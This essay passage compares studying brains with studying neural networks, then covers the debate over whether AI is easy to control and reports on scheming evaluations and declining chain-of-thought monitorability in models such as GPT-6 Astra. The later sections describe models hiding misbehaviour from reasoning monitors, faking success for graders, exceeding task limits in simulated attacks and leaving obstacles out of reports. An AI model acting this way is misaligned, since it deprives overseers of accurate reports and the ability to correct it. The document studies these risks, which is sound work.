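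Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the wiring diagram predicts which neurons influence which. They bred worms whose neurons glow when active and can be switched on with light. Every 30 seconds they aimed the light at one neuron and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs passed a strict test of whether one neuron reliably influences the other.

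For comparison, the researchers simulated the worm's nervous system from its wiring. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and used gene activity to infer whether it excited or inhibited. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response did tend to respond more, but predicting the same average response for every pair would have produced smaller errors than the simulation did. Many neurons with a direct connection had no detectable influence on each other.

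Wrong guesses about the strengths of the connections could have explained this, so Randi and colleagues had a computer find the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, using only the connections in the diagram. The fit improved but was still poor, so some of the influence was evidently travelling by routes missing from the diagram.

Neurons can also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without passing through a synapse. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in worms with normal chemical release, but weakly or not at all in mutants with a defect in this kind of release.

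The experiment has its own weaknesses. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes had left them so sluggish that when free they crawled at a fifth of normal speed or less. Some of the disagreement may come from mistaken assumptions in the simulation. Drifting chemicals may also matter less in a large brain, where they have further to travel. Still, the study gives a good idea of what a wiring diagram omits:

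- **Strength and sign.** The worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but excites it overall because it also releases others.
- **Timing.** The diagram doesn't show how quickly a signal takes effect or how long it lasts.
- **Change.** Learning alters connections, and an animal's internal state can strengthen some and silence others.
- **Signals outside synapses**, like those from RID.
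- **The neurons themselves.** Two neurons with the same inputs may respond differently, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers have measured these properties in only a few worm neurons.

Wiring also varies between individuals. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

The worm is an imperfect example of complete access without understanding, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A wiring diagram is far from complete access, and much of what was missing after 1986 was data. The simulated 6502 chip is a clearer example because every wire was in view. A trained network is like the chip, since its file includes the strength and sign of every connection and no signal travels outside those connections. Someone with the weights starts with everything that worm researchers are still trying to measure, but still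 has to work out how the network does what it does.

More access did improve prediction in the worm, where the responses that Randi and colleagues measured predicted spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did. Modellers can now check their work against those measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) does this by stimulating simulated neurons one at a time. But the table of 23,433 responses doesn't provide a short explanation of why a worm turns left.

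A wiring diagram can be much more useful for a narrow question. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fruit fly map into a simulation of over 127,000 neurons. They inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits others from its predicted chemical messenger, and gave every synapse the same basic strength, which they tuned on a known feeding circuit. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91 per cent of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments. The simulated neurons are silent until stimulated, and the model leaves out most chemical modulation, so it is far from simulating a whole fly. But for some circuits, knowing which neurons connect to which seems to be most of what is needed to predict what the circuit does.

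### Changing one thing, and doing it again

Recordings show which neurons are active together, but finding causes requires changing something. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* applies the same test for causation to brains and networks. One thing directly causes another if some change to the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed.

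An experimenter can change one part of a network while holding the rest fixed. She can only come close to this in a brain, because the rest of it keeps changing. Her best tool is optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. In flies, researchers can often target a single type of neuron. In mice, the light reaches only a little over a millimetre into the brain. Researchers can't use optogenetics in the brains of living people, and alternatives such as magnetic stimulation through the skull affect large groups of neurons at once.

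Neuroscientists also lose their subjects when animals die, probes have to come out, or neurons change. By contrast, Olah and his colleagues all know unit 447 in one layer of a public image network as a car detector, and anyone can examine it. With today's language models, outsiders can do this only if the model is open.

Biologists have an offsetting advantage, because evolution gave worms of the same species much the same nervous system. They can expect the neuron called AVA to play a part in backward movement in each new worm they study, but they would have no such expectation about the role of unit 447 in a newly trained network.

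### Understanding people without reading their brains

People also benefit from having a common plan. If a man looks at the clouds and goes back for his umbrella, his neighbour can explain, without knowing anything about neurons, that the man thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Someone using it assumes that a person has certain beliefs and desires, and predicts that the person will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true.

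The method works partly because people have similar bodies and needs, so each of them can ask what she would do in another's place. A driver who passes hundreds of strangers a day assumes that they all want to avoid a crash, and she is almost always right, though she knows nothing else about them. People can also say what they want, and their acquaintances can compare this with what they do over many years.

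A language model gives people some of the evidence they use to understand each other. It replies in ordinary language, and people can often predict its replies quite well by treating it as if it wanted to be helpful. But it has no human body or childhood, and human-sounding text is weak evidence that a human-like process produced it.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something. A faithful emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. They call the diary model a simulation because it matches the person's outputs without necessarily reproducing what caused them. Early writers on AI risk hoped to trust an emulation because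 they knew the original person, and that hope depended on the same internal causes producing the emulation's behavior.

The intentional stance may therefore work for a network on familiar questions and then fail on an unfamiliar one, without any sign of this in the earlier successes. People also misjudge each other in unfamiliar situations, but even a stranger gets tired, hungry and frightened, which rules out many things he might otherwise do. An image network can change its answer when an image is altered too slightly for anyone to see, and no belief or desire explains that.

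### How well people know their own reasons

Everyday explanations of behaviour rely heavily on what people say about their own reasons, and psychologists have good evidence that people can be wrong about those reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

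In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. The participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they justified a choice they hadn't made, occasionally by praising something that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

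People aren't much better at detecting deception in one another. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments from about 200 documents. Participants judged whether a speaker was lying, without special equipment or training, and were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Outside the laboratory, people have more evidence, such as witnesses and the speaker's past behaviour.

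These studies don't show that people have no idea why they do things. The shoppers had no good reason to give because the stockings were identical, and little depended on the choice of a face. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their current thoughts much more accurately than they explain the causes of their behaviour afterwards. For example, someone who works through a sum aloud describes her thinking more reliably than someone who explains why she liked a pair of stockings.

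Claude's mistaken claim that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one closely resembles the shoppers' explanations, but an investigator has better ways to check it. Nisbett and Wilson's figures show that position influenced the shoppers as a group. They can't show whether a particular shopper would have chosen differently if her favourite pair had been on the left, because nobody can rerun her choice with the pairs in a different order. An experimenter could do that if a network had made the choice.

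### Does AI face a double standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that if people often can't explain their own decisions, it may be unreasonable to demand more of machines. According to Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, they think much proposed regulation would hold AI to a standard of transparency higher than normal and higher than necessary. A judge, for example, gives her reasons rather than a scan of her brain, and a higher court considers whether those reasons support the decision.

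Zerilli and colleagues concluded that explanations of automated decisions should also take this form, giving reasons comparable to a person's beliefs and aims, and should not have to describe how the system works internally. If regulators insist on more, they might reject a useful tool and leave the decision to a person whose decisions are no easier to explain.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that a higher standard for AI is justified in some situations, including some in automated driving. If a human driver hits a cyclist and says that the sun was in his eyes, other people know roughly what went wrong and when it might happen again. If a car's network fails to detect the cyclist, engineers can't tell from "it didn't see her" whether it will miss the next one. Every car with the same software may have the same fault, and engineers may well need to know how the network works internally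 to correct it.

Zerilli and colleagues seem right that an explanation has to give reasons for people to be able to use it. But reasons are worth having only if they at least partly influenced the decision. Software could attach a sensible reason to each of a network's outputs even if none of those reasons had affected the outputs. The judge's stated reasons may also be partly invented, as the stockings experiment suggests, but lawyers can hold her to them in the next case.

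Scale is another reason to hold networks to a higher standard than people. Suppose one of a bank's 1,000 loan officers is prejudiced. About one applicant in 1,000 will deal with him. If the bank replaces all the officers with a network that has the same prejudice, it will affect every applicant. But the bank can then correct the prejudice everywhere by correcting one network, which no training course could do for 1,000 officers.

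Ross thinks networks should be compared with experts rather than ordinary people. A patient can't fully follow her doctor's reasoning without similar training, but she can reasonably defer to him. On this view, people want transparency mainly as a sign that they can trust a system, so an opaque system may be acceptable if they can establish trust another way.

The comparison with doctors only partly holds. A patient can defer to a doctor partly because other doctors can follow the reasoning and object to it. Ross acknowledges that there may be nobody who can do this for a very complex model.

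A long record of correct decisions can make up for some of this, and so can experiments. The bank can rerun a network on the same loan applications with only the addresses changed, but it can't have a loan officer judge them again as if for the first time. A regulator might therefore reasonably hold the two to different standards, asking the officer for his reasons and the bank for the results of the reruns.

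## Whether access makes AI easier to align than people

A bank can correct its lending network for every branch at once, which it can't do with its loan officers. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose used differences like this one to argue that AI systems will remain much more controllable than people for the foreseeable future, even if they surpass people in ability. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent.

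Several safety researchers, including Steven Byrnes, Nate Soares and Samuel Marks, replied. They all accepted that developers have far better access to a network than anyone has to a brain, but disagreed with Pope and Belrose about how much of the alignment problem this access solves.

### The case for optimism

Parents can't see or adjust a child's neurons, so they set an example and reward or punish behaviour. In passages that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Pope and Belrose say this works strikingly well, since most people turn out reasonably sociable, but is unreliable, because children sometimes do the exact opposite of what their parents tell them. If people could observe and modify everything in a brain, an algorithm could calculate which connections to change to get the behaviour they wanted. Developers already do this with neural networks,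 using the gradient.

In an earlier essay, Pope compared three ways to influence a person or an AI: changing what it perceives, shaping how it learns, and intervening in its internal processing as it acts. An employer gets one conversation to persuade an employee, who will remember it if it goes badly. A developer can try thousands of prompts on copies of a network, and no copy remembers the other attempts. Developers also choose the training data and the exact score for each reply, while parents have little idea how a scolding changes a child's brain. Employers may not put electrodes in an employee's head, but developers routinely steer networks by changing their internal processing.

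Pope expected research on controlling AI to move quickly for similar reasons. Spending $50 million on a treatment that made one person perfectly controllable would be a poor investment, but spending the same sum on a network would be worthwhile because the result would apply to every copy.

Belrose also argued from the brain's reward system, which changes the brain's connections from the inside. Its signals are easy to fool and simple enough for genes to encode, yet they reliably give people empathy for their friends, parental feelings and a desire for revenge. Developers play this system's role when they train a network, and they can use much more sophisticated signals.

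Byrnes thinks parents deserve little credit for how children turn out. In his view, children become kind mostly because evolution gave them drives that make them want to fit in and imitate others. He thinks crediting parents for a child's kindness is about as absurd as crediting them for her four-chambered heart, though he grants that neglect or abuse can do great harm. He guesses that a few hundred lines of code would describe the drives behind compassion, but nobody knows what those lines are. The scores that developers use in training approximate adults' preferences rather than these drives.

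If Byrnes is right, human upbringing is weak evidence that outside pressure produces good values, or that more precise pressure would do better. Belrose avoids part of this objection by crediting the innate reward system from the start, but still assumes that the rewards developers choose will work as well as those evolution refined over millions of years. Belrose's list also includes revenge, which developers would not want to instil in an AI.

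### Whether training would remove a secret plan

The boldest claim in Pope and Belrose's joint essay is that gradient descent would detect and weaken an AI's hidden plan to murder someone, because training can convert the parts of the network that hold the plan into parts that improve the network's performance.

The exclusive-or network shows when this works. Add a third unit to its middle layer:

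h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 3)

output = h1 − 2·h2 + 5·h3

For the four standard inputs, the sum is never more than 2, so h3 is always 0 and the network gets every answer right. A small change to any of h3's weights doesn't affect the output on those inputs, so the gradient for each of those weights is zero, and it would be zero even if the rest of the network still made mistakes. But given inputs of 3 and 1, the network now outputs 3 instead of −2. The gradient covers every weight in the network, as Pope and Belrose say, but it measures only each weight's effect on the training examples.

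Belrose also argued that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well. Many developers add a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At 0.1 per cent per step, the 5 in front of h3 falls to about 1.8 after 1,000 steps, while the gradient pushes the useful weights back up. In a large network, most units are also active on some of the training data, so training can reuse them. For both reasons, an idle plan might well not last.

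A plan to behave well until training is over would help a network produce replies that score well, so training would strengthen it just as it would strengthen sincere good behaviour. Pope responds that training favours procedures that take few layers, because there are more ways to fit them into a network. In an 80-layer network, a procedure that needs all 80 layers fits in only one position, while one that needs 40 consecutive layers can start at any of 41. Scheming would take extra steps, because the network would have to work out that behaving well now will serve some other aim later. This seems a fair reason to expect plain good behaviour more often than scheming, but it's much weaker for models that reason in writing, since they can take many more steps than they have layers.

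Byrnes pointed out that people can have a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. Belrose didn't see why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite every such desire. Byrnes suspects that the brain learns desires much more crudely than gradient descent does, so the human case doesn't tell us whether training would overwrite a secret desire in a network.

### Easy to mould and hard to understand

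Belrose had also written that people can analyse and manipulate networks however they want "at essentially no cost". Byrnes thought this was plainly false of analysis. He compared a trained model to a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. He predicted that a software engineer given a terabyte of compiled program would probably call it closer to a black box than a white one, even though she could step through every instruction. He also compared it to walking past a dumpster with a suitcase full of money inside. You could easily take the money, but you don't know it's there.

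Belrose replied that a compiled program takes a lot of work to change, whereas someone can fine-tune a network with a trillion weights to do many different things. If she worries that the old behaviour survives the fine-tuning, she can have the fine-tuned model write new training data and train a fresh network on it. Byrnes answered that this makes the network easy to change, but that has little to do with whether anyone understands it.

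By then Byrnes and Belrose disagreed more about terminology than about networks. Byrnes didn't object to calling a network a black box with an extra output for the gradient. But he didn't think the gradient and the ordinary output were enough to make powerful AI safe, whereas Belrose thought that being able to run gradient-based training cheaply was sufficient for good-enough alignment.

In his reply to the joint essay, Byrnes asked everyone to stop using "black box" and "white box", and offered two statements that he hoped both sides would accept:

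- If a language model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, it might take decades of work to give a satisfying answer to why it didn't output "banana". If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers could probably explain why fairly quickly. The programmers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, could often explain its oddities in minutes.
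- Anyone who trains a language model can view all of its weights and activations and perform gradient descent on it. Nobody can do this with even a mouse's brain.

Byrnes thought neither statement was enough by itself to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic. Kaj Sotala questioned the first in the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, because he expected researchers to have fairly rigorous tools for such questions in less than a decade. Researchers have since used circuit tracing to explain some answers, such as the one about the capital of Texas. "Decades" therefore now looks too pessimistic for the easier cases, though most of what a large model does remains unexplained.

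### Understanding in the wrong order

Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote a quick reply after skimming the essay. He thought that having the weights was a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of interpretability research undermined it. He also expected researchers to learn enough to make networks more capable well before they understood enough to align one. As they begin to see how a network works, they will probably notice that it does some things twice or inefficiently, and they can use this to build a better one. Anyone relying on understanding to align AI would therefore have to stop work on capabilities in the meantime, just as that work was becoming easier and cheaper.

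Pope replied that Soares had completely misunderstood the argument, which was that an optimiser with access to a system's internals controls the system better than one without, even if the person using the optimiser has no idea how the system works. Pope said this had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

Pope was right about what the essay claimed. But Soares's worry still applies to anyone who hopes interpretability will later provide what training can't, and things have happened in the order he feared at least once. In 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues borrowed a task from interpretability research on how language models continue repeated patterns. They found that a rival kind of network did badly at it, and used what they learned to design a better version.

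Interpretability also seems likely to improve capability before safety because safety requires more understanding. A single discovery about where a network wastes computation can make it more capable, but researchers would have to understand nearly all of a network to show that it has no dangerous aim. However, most progress in capability so far has come from larger computers, more data and better training methods. If interpretability contributes little to capability, it will do little harm if those gains come first. Partial understanding also helps safety, for instance when it identifies a direction in the network's activations that researchers can use to steer its behavior.

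Soares also worried that the first theory of how AI systems think would have to hold for systems much more intelligent than any its authors had studied. Newton's mechanics passed many tests but still turned out to be wrong at very high energies. Physicists could learn from that failure and try again, but Soares thinks the first failure with a superhuman AI might be fatal.

### Four parts of alignment

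Developers have to state what they want, build it into the system, check whether they succeeded, and fix whatever went wrong. Suppose an airline wants passengers to get honest answers about delays. It could give the job to a clerk, a hand-written program, or a language model.

| Task | What helps most | Clerk | Hand-written program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the aim | Shared background, none of the three properties | One sentence will do | Rules for every case | A sentence and some examples |
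| Instilling it | Malleability | Slow, and limited by her character | Writing the rule is enough | Fast for anything graders can judge |
| Checking it | Access for foreseen situations, intelligibility for others | Her record, and knowledge of what people want | Reading, testing, sometimes proof | Huge numbers of reruns, partial readings of internals |
| Correcting it | Malleability | Slow, one clerk at a time | Edit the faulty line | Retrain every copy at once, with some risk of side effects |

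The clerk already knows what honesty is, while the programmer has to decide what counts as a delay, which cause to report if there are two, and what to show when the airline's records disagree. A language model is closer to the clerk, because it has learned from human writing how people use the word "honesty". Marks agreed with the optimists that AI systems shouldn't have much difficulty imitating human value judgements, including people's uncertainty about them. Soares objected that nobody had doubted that AI would be able to figure out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Pope replied that he and Belrose had been making a claim about caring. They think networks easily learn human values and base decisions on them, so developers will have an aligned AI before they have one that could destroy civilisation.

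Whether Pope is right depends on how well training instils the intended aim. The airline can hire an honest clerk and pay her well, but it can't rewrite her character. It can, however, train a language model on thousands of scored replies in an afternoon. This requires access to the model's weights as well as a model that training can change, because estimating the gradient without that access takes so much computation. But training instils whatever earned high scores, which might be a habit of sounding frank rather than honesty.

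The airline can check the model by giving it 100,000 invented delays and changing one detail at a time. It can't do this with the clerk, but her manager can guess fairly well how she would behave if nobody were listening, because he knows what people fear and want. Someone who reads the hand-written program can work out what it will do in cases nobody has tested. The model has neither human motives nor readable rules, so although it is the easiest of the three to test in situations someone has thought of, it may be the hardest to predict in others.

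Suppose the airline then finds that the model blames the weather for delays that a crew shortage caused. It can retrain the model and replace every copy within a day, while a clerk might take months to change a habit, and the airline would have to talk to each of her colleagues separately. The hand-written program is safer to correct than the model, because a programmer can usually tell what else an edit will affect. Retraining can have side effects that nobody predicted, as when training a model on insecure code made it give malicious answers on other subjects.

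Good behaviour is therefore clearly easier to instil and correct in networks than in people. This advantage is worth much less if nobody can tell good behaviour from bad, because developers would then efficiently instil the wrong behaviour and never learn that it needed correcting.

Malleability also helps people other than the developer. Pope argued that jailbreaks don't show that AI is hard to control, because the user who writes one is controlling the AI. Marks was unconvinced, because the developer wanted a model that would never make racist remarks whatever its input, and a little pressure from a user defeated that aim. Pope is right that a person is still in control, but that does little to help a developer who is trying to prevent harm.

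One reader of Pope's earlier essay argued that the features that make software easy for people to control would also make it easy for a human-level AI to modify itself. A person can't delete her craving for junk food, but an AI with access to its own weights might be able to do the equivalent. Pope agreed that AIs would be better than people at controlling themselves and other AIs, but he considered an AI's dependence on other people's hardware another restriction that people don't face.

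### Conditions that would test the optimists

Marks accepted the advantages that the optimists cited: access to a model's internals, better control over training and rewards, and better experiments. He was also very optimistic about language models not much smarter than people. He worried about systems far smarter than any human, which developers would align in a laboratory and then release into a world where much of the systems' behavior would be hard to monitor. He thought Pope and Belrose might be discussing a different kind of system.

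One of his concerns was that training rewards what looks good to graders. Suppose a grader gives 0.9 for a task that seems finished, 0.3 for an honest admission of failure, and 0 for a fake success that she catches. If she catches half of the fakes, faking earns 0.45 on average, so training favours it over admitting failure. She has to catch more than two thirds of them before honesty scores higher. Access doesn't help with this, and a precise optimiser could even do harm, since it can fit a model to a flawed score more closely than any parent's scolding could shape a child.

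The optimists answer that human values are easy for a network to learn, and that even the brain's crude rewards produce decent people. Marks replied that being easy to learn won't help if something else consistently scores higher. He also described an AI that knows its overseers reward it by pressing a thumbs-up button. If button presses and the overseers' happiness have always gone together in training, the AI might come to value either one. He didn't find the comparison with people reassuring, because many people become addicted to things that act directly on the brain's rewards. Developers can improve the score. AI agents have already done so for several known failures in small models, but only where someone could measure the failure.

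Byrnes raised the problem of systems that keep learning while people use them. The language models he discussed in 2023 didn't change their weights as they worked, but he expected the most powerful future AI to learn continually, as brains do. Reading the morning newspaper would slightly change such an AI, so the results of earlier experiments on it might no longer hold.

Belrose's answer was to include this learning in the experiments. Developers can let the AI learn for a while in different environments and observe the results, or return it to an earlier state. Belrose also argued that if continual learning makes a system unstable, the system's abilities will suffer as well as its alignment, so developers will have a reason to fix the problem. This seems right for one system, but if a million assistants each learn from a different user, they soon become a million different networks. Ruling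 out a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 inputs takes about 300,000 trials, so testing every network would take 300 billion trials, and the results would soon be out of date. The optimists' answer works best if developers decide when the weights change and test each new version before many people use it.

An AI's work may also become too difficult for its overseers to judge. For example, a grader may not be able to tell whether a 500-page design for a power station contains a deliberate flaw. But Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next, and see no obvious point where this has to stop.

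Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, pointed out that this depends on what "control" means. If each generation can make sure that the next is truly aligned with it, he thinks the argument works. But developers might manage only to restrict and monitor a more capable AI closely enough to get useful work from it safely. That AI might still betray them on the first task too difficult for anyone to oversee. Even with the stronger kind of control, small risks add up. If each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is about 82 per cent. Greenblatt was fairly hopeful that AI could speed up safety research enough to help, particularly if developers could delay for one to three years at a critical point. Marks also thought there was reasonable hope that each generation could help align the next, but not enough to justify putting the risk below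 1 per cent without a concrete proposal. He guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with the optimists.

Another difficulty arises when developers train a network to satisfy the measurement they use to check it. Yudkowsky warned in his 2022 list that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports a similar result from OpenAI, where a model penalised for what it wrote in its reasoning kept misbehaving but no longer revealed this in its reasoning.

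Optimists can answer that developers don't have to train on every measurement. They can keep some only for checking, which a parent can't do with a child who notices what gets her into trouble. This is good advice, but it's hard to follow completely, because developers also use checks to decide which version of a model to release. If a check passes 5 per cent of bad versions, and developers keep revising until something passes, the chance that a bad version passes within 20 attempts is about 64 per cent, even though they never trained on the check.

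### Yudkowsky, Soares and Carlsmith

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky complains that nobody knows what is going on inside the huge arrays of numbers that make up modern AI. But he doesn't think knowing would be enough. If researchers discovered that a moderately capable system was planning to kill people, they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable one that wasn't. A careful company might refuse to run the system, but a less careful one could build something similar a couple of years later. On his view, better understanding would mostly help developers check what a system is planning, and wouldn't give them a reliable way to instil the right aims.

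He also argued that training a system on a particular goal doesn't ensure that the system will pursue that goal, and that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, because experiments on weak systems might not show how a system will behave once it can overpower its makers. Belrose replied to this sort of argument that progress will probably be gradual, with each system only modestly more powerful than the last, so developers can learn from their mistakes. The usefulness of access therefore depends partly on how fast progress is, because developers can restore an earlier version of a network after a failure only if the failure leaves them able to.

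In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as something people grow rather than craft. They compare a network's weights to DNA, and suggest that biologists know more about how DNA produces a person's traits than engineers know about how weights produce an AI's behaviour. A laboratory can read a person's whole genome, but nobody could use it to predict what that person will say in a particular conversation.

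The comparison between DNA and a network's weights works well for access and intelligibility, because a complete readout of either needn't explain behaviour. It works less well for malleability. At every step of training, developers calculate how a change to each weight would have affected the network's output, and alter all the weights accordingly. Nobody can do the same with an adult's DNA after she makes a rude remark. DNA also affects behaviour only through years of growth and experience, whereas a developer can change a network's weights and see the effect within seconds. The comparison therefore understates what developers can do to a network without understanding it.

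The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a middle position in a series of essays in 2025. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he treats alignment largely as a problem of generalisation. Developers can safely test an AI only in situations where it couldn't cause a catastrophe, but they need it to behave well where it could, and they may have no room for mistakes there. He suggests that developers take four steps: get the AI to follow instructions in the safe tests, make sure it isn't faking, learn enough about how good behaviour generalises to be confident that it will continue, and give the AI good instructions.

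Access helps with this programme because developers can vary the tests and compare thousands of networks with different training. Experiments may not be enough for the second step, since a system that is faking could pass all of them, so Carlsmith wants better ways to see how AI systems reason as well as a better science of their behaviour. He also argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that an AI's motives could be rather alien and still be safe, as long as it reliably rejects the opportunities to seize power that it actually gets. This makes it easier to instil suitable motives, but somebody still has to check that the AI would reject those opportunities.

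### Better scores and less readable reasoning

OpenAI ran into this problem with checking in 2025, when it trained o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the share of tests in which o3 withheld or distorted relevant information then fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and o4-mini's share fell from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent. No one has made people 30 times less deceptive with similar training. But OpenAI cautions that the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests. The results also depend on researchers being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning.

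Written reasoning became a less dependable guide in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but also better at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

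Some of the results point in different directions:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its written reasoning when instructed to (medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| More serious flags for misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
| Completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment | 6.3% | 29.2% |

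The first and last rows come from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The article also reports that in some of the successful simulated attacks in OpenAI's monitoring tests, Astra used its tools without writing any reasoning.

OpenAI had full access to both Sol and Astra and could read every weight in each. By most of its own measures, training had made Astra behave better, but Astra's reasons were harder to read. A model can therefore become harder to understand even when access stays the same and training improves its behaviour.

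Less readable reasoning makes it harder to know how well a model behaves. This is a problem even if, as an optimist could say, good behaviour matters more than readable reasoning. If Sol misbehaved in 2 per cent of tasks and a monitor caught 90 per cent of these cases, it would flag 1.8 per cent of all tasks. If Astra misbehaved just as often but the monitor caught only 45 per cent of cases, the flags would halve without any improvement in the model. OpenAI's monitors do use written reasoning, so this could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, because OpenAI found improvements on several other tests too.

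The simulated attacks in the last row come from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway. It went beyond them much less often when the researchers told it explicitly that anything not on their list was out of bounds. At least part of this failure therefore came from how they had stated the aim, and they could correct that part without knowing anything about Astra's weights. They could tell from its written reasoning alone that it had recognised the limits.

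OpenAI stresses that its most worrying results come from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. In some tests, according to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The findings therefore show that Astra can make itself harder to monitor, but they are much weaker evidence that it tends to do so in ordinary use.

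The trend has continued in a later model, though. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, relays OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but shows more signs of recognising tests and is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them. It is also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. thezvi concludes that monitoring the chain of thought has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will. That may be too strong for now, since thezvi accepts that monitors can still catch particular sabotage attempts when they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

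OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that understanding what models can do gets harder as they become more capable, and that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment (Bensinger, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, 2026). Inc. Russia describes a study in which OpenAI researchers attributed less readable reasoning to network design, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to greater capability. Earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power to run.

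According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a design called a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers several times. A 40-layer network that loops through its layers four times does 160 layers' worth of processing before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

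Such a standard would use an advantage that AI developers have over parents and employers. Developers can choose designs in which the model does more of its reasoning in text, whereas nobody can redesign people to think aloud. A company that chooses such a design may have to accept a model that is slower and more expensive to run, while its competitors are free to choose otherwise.
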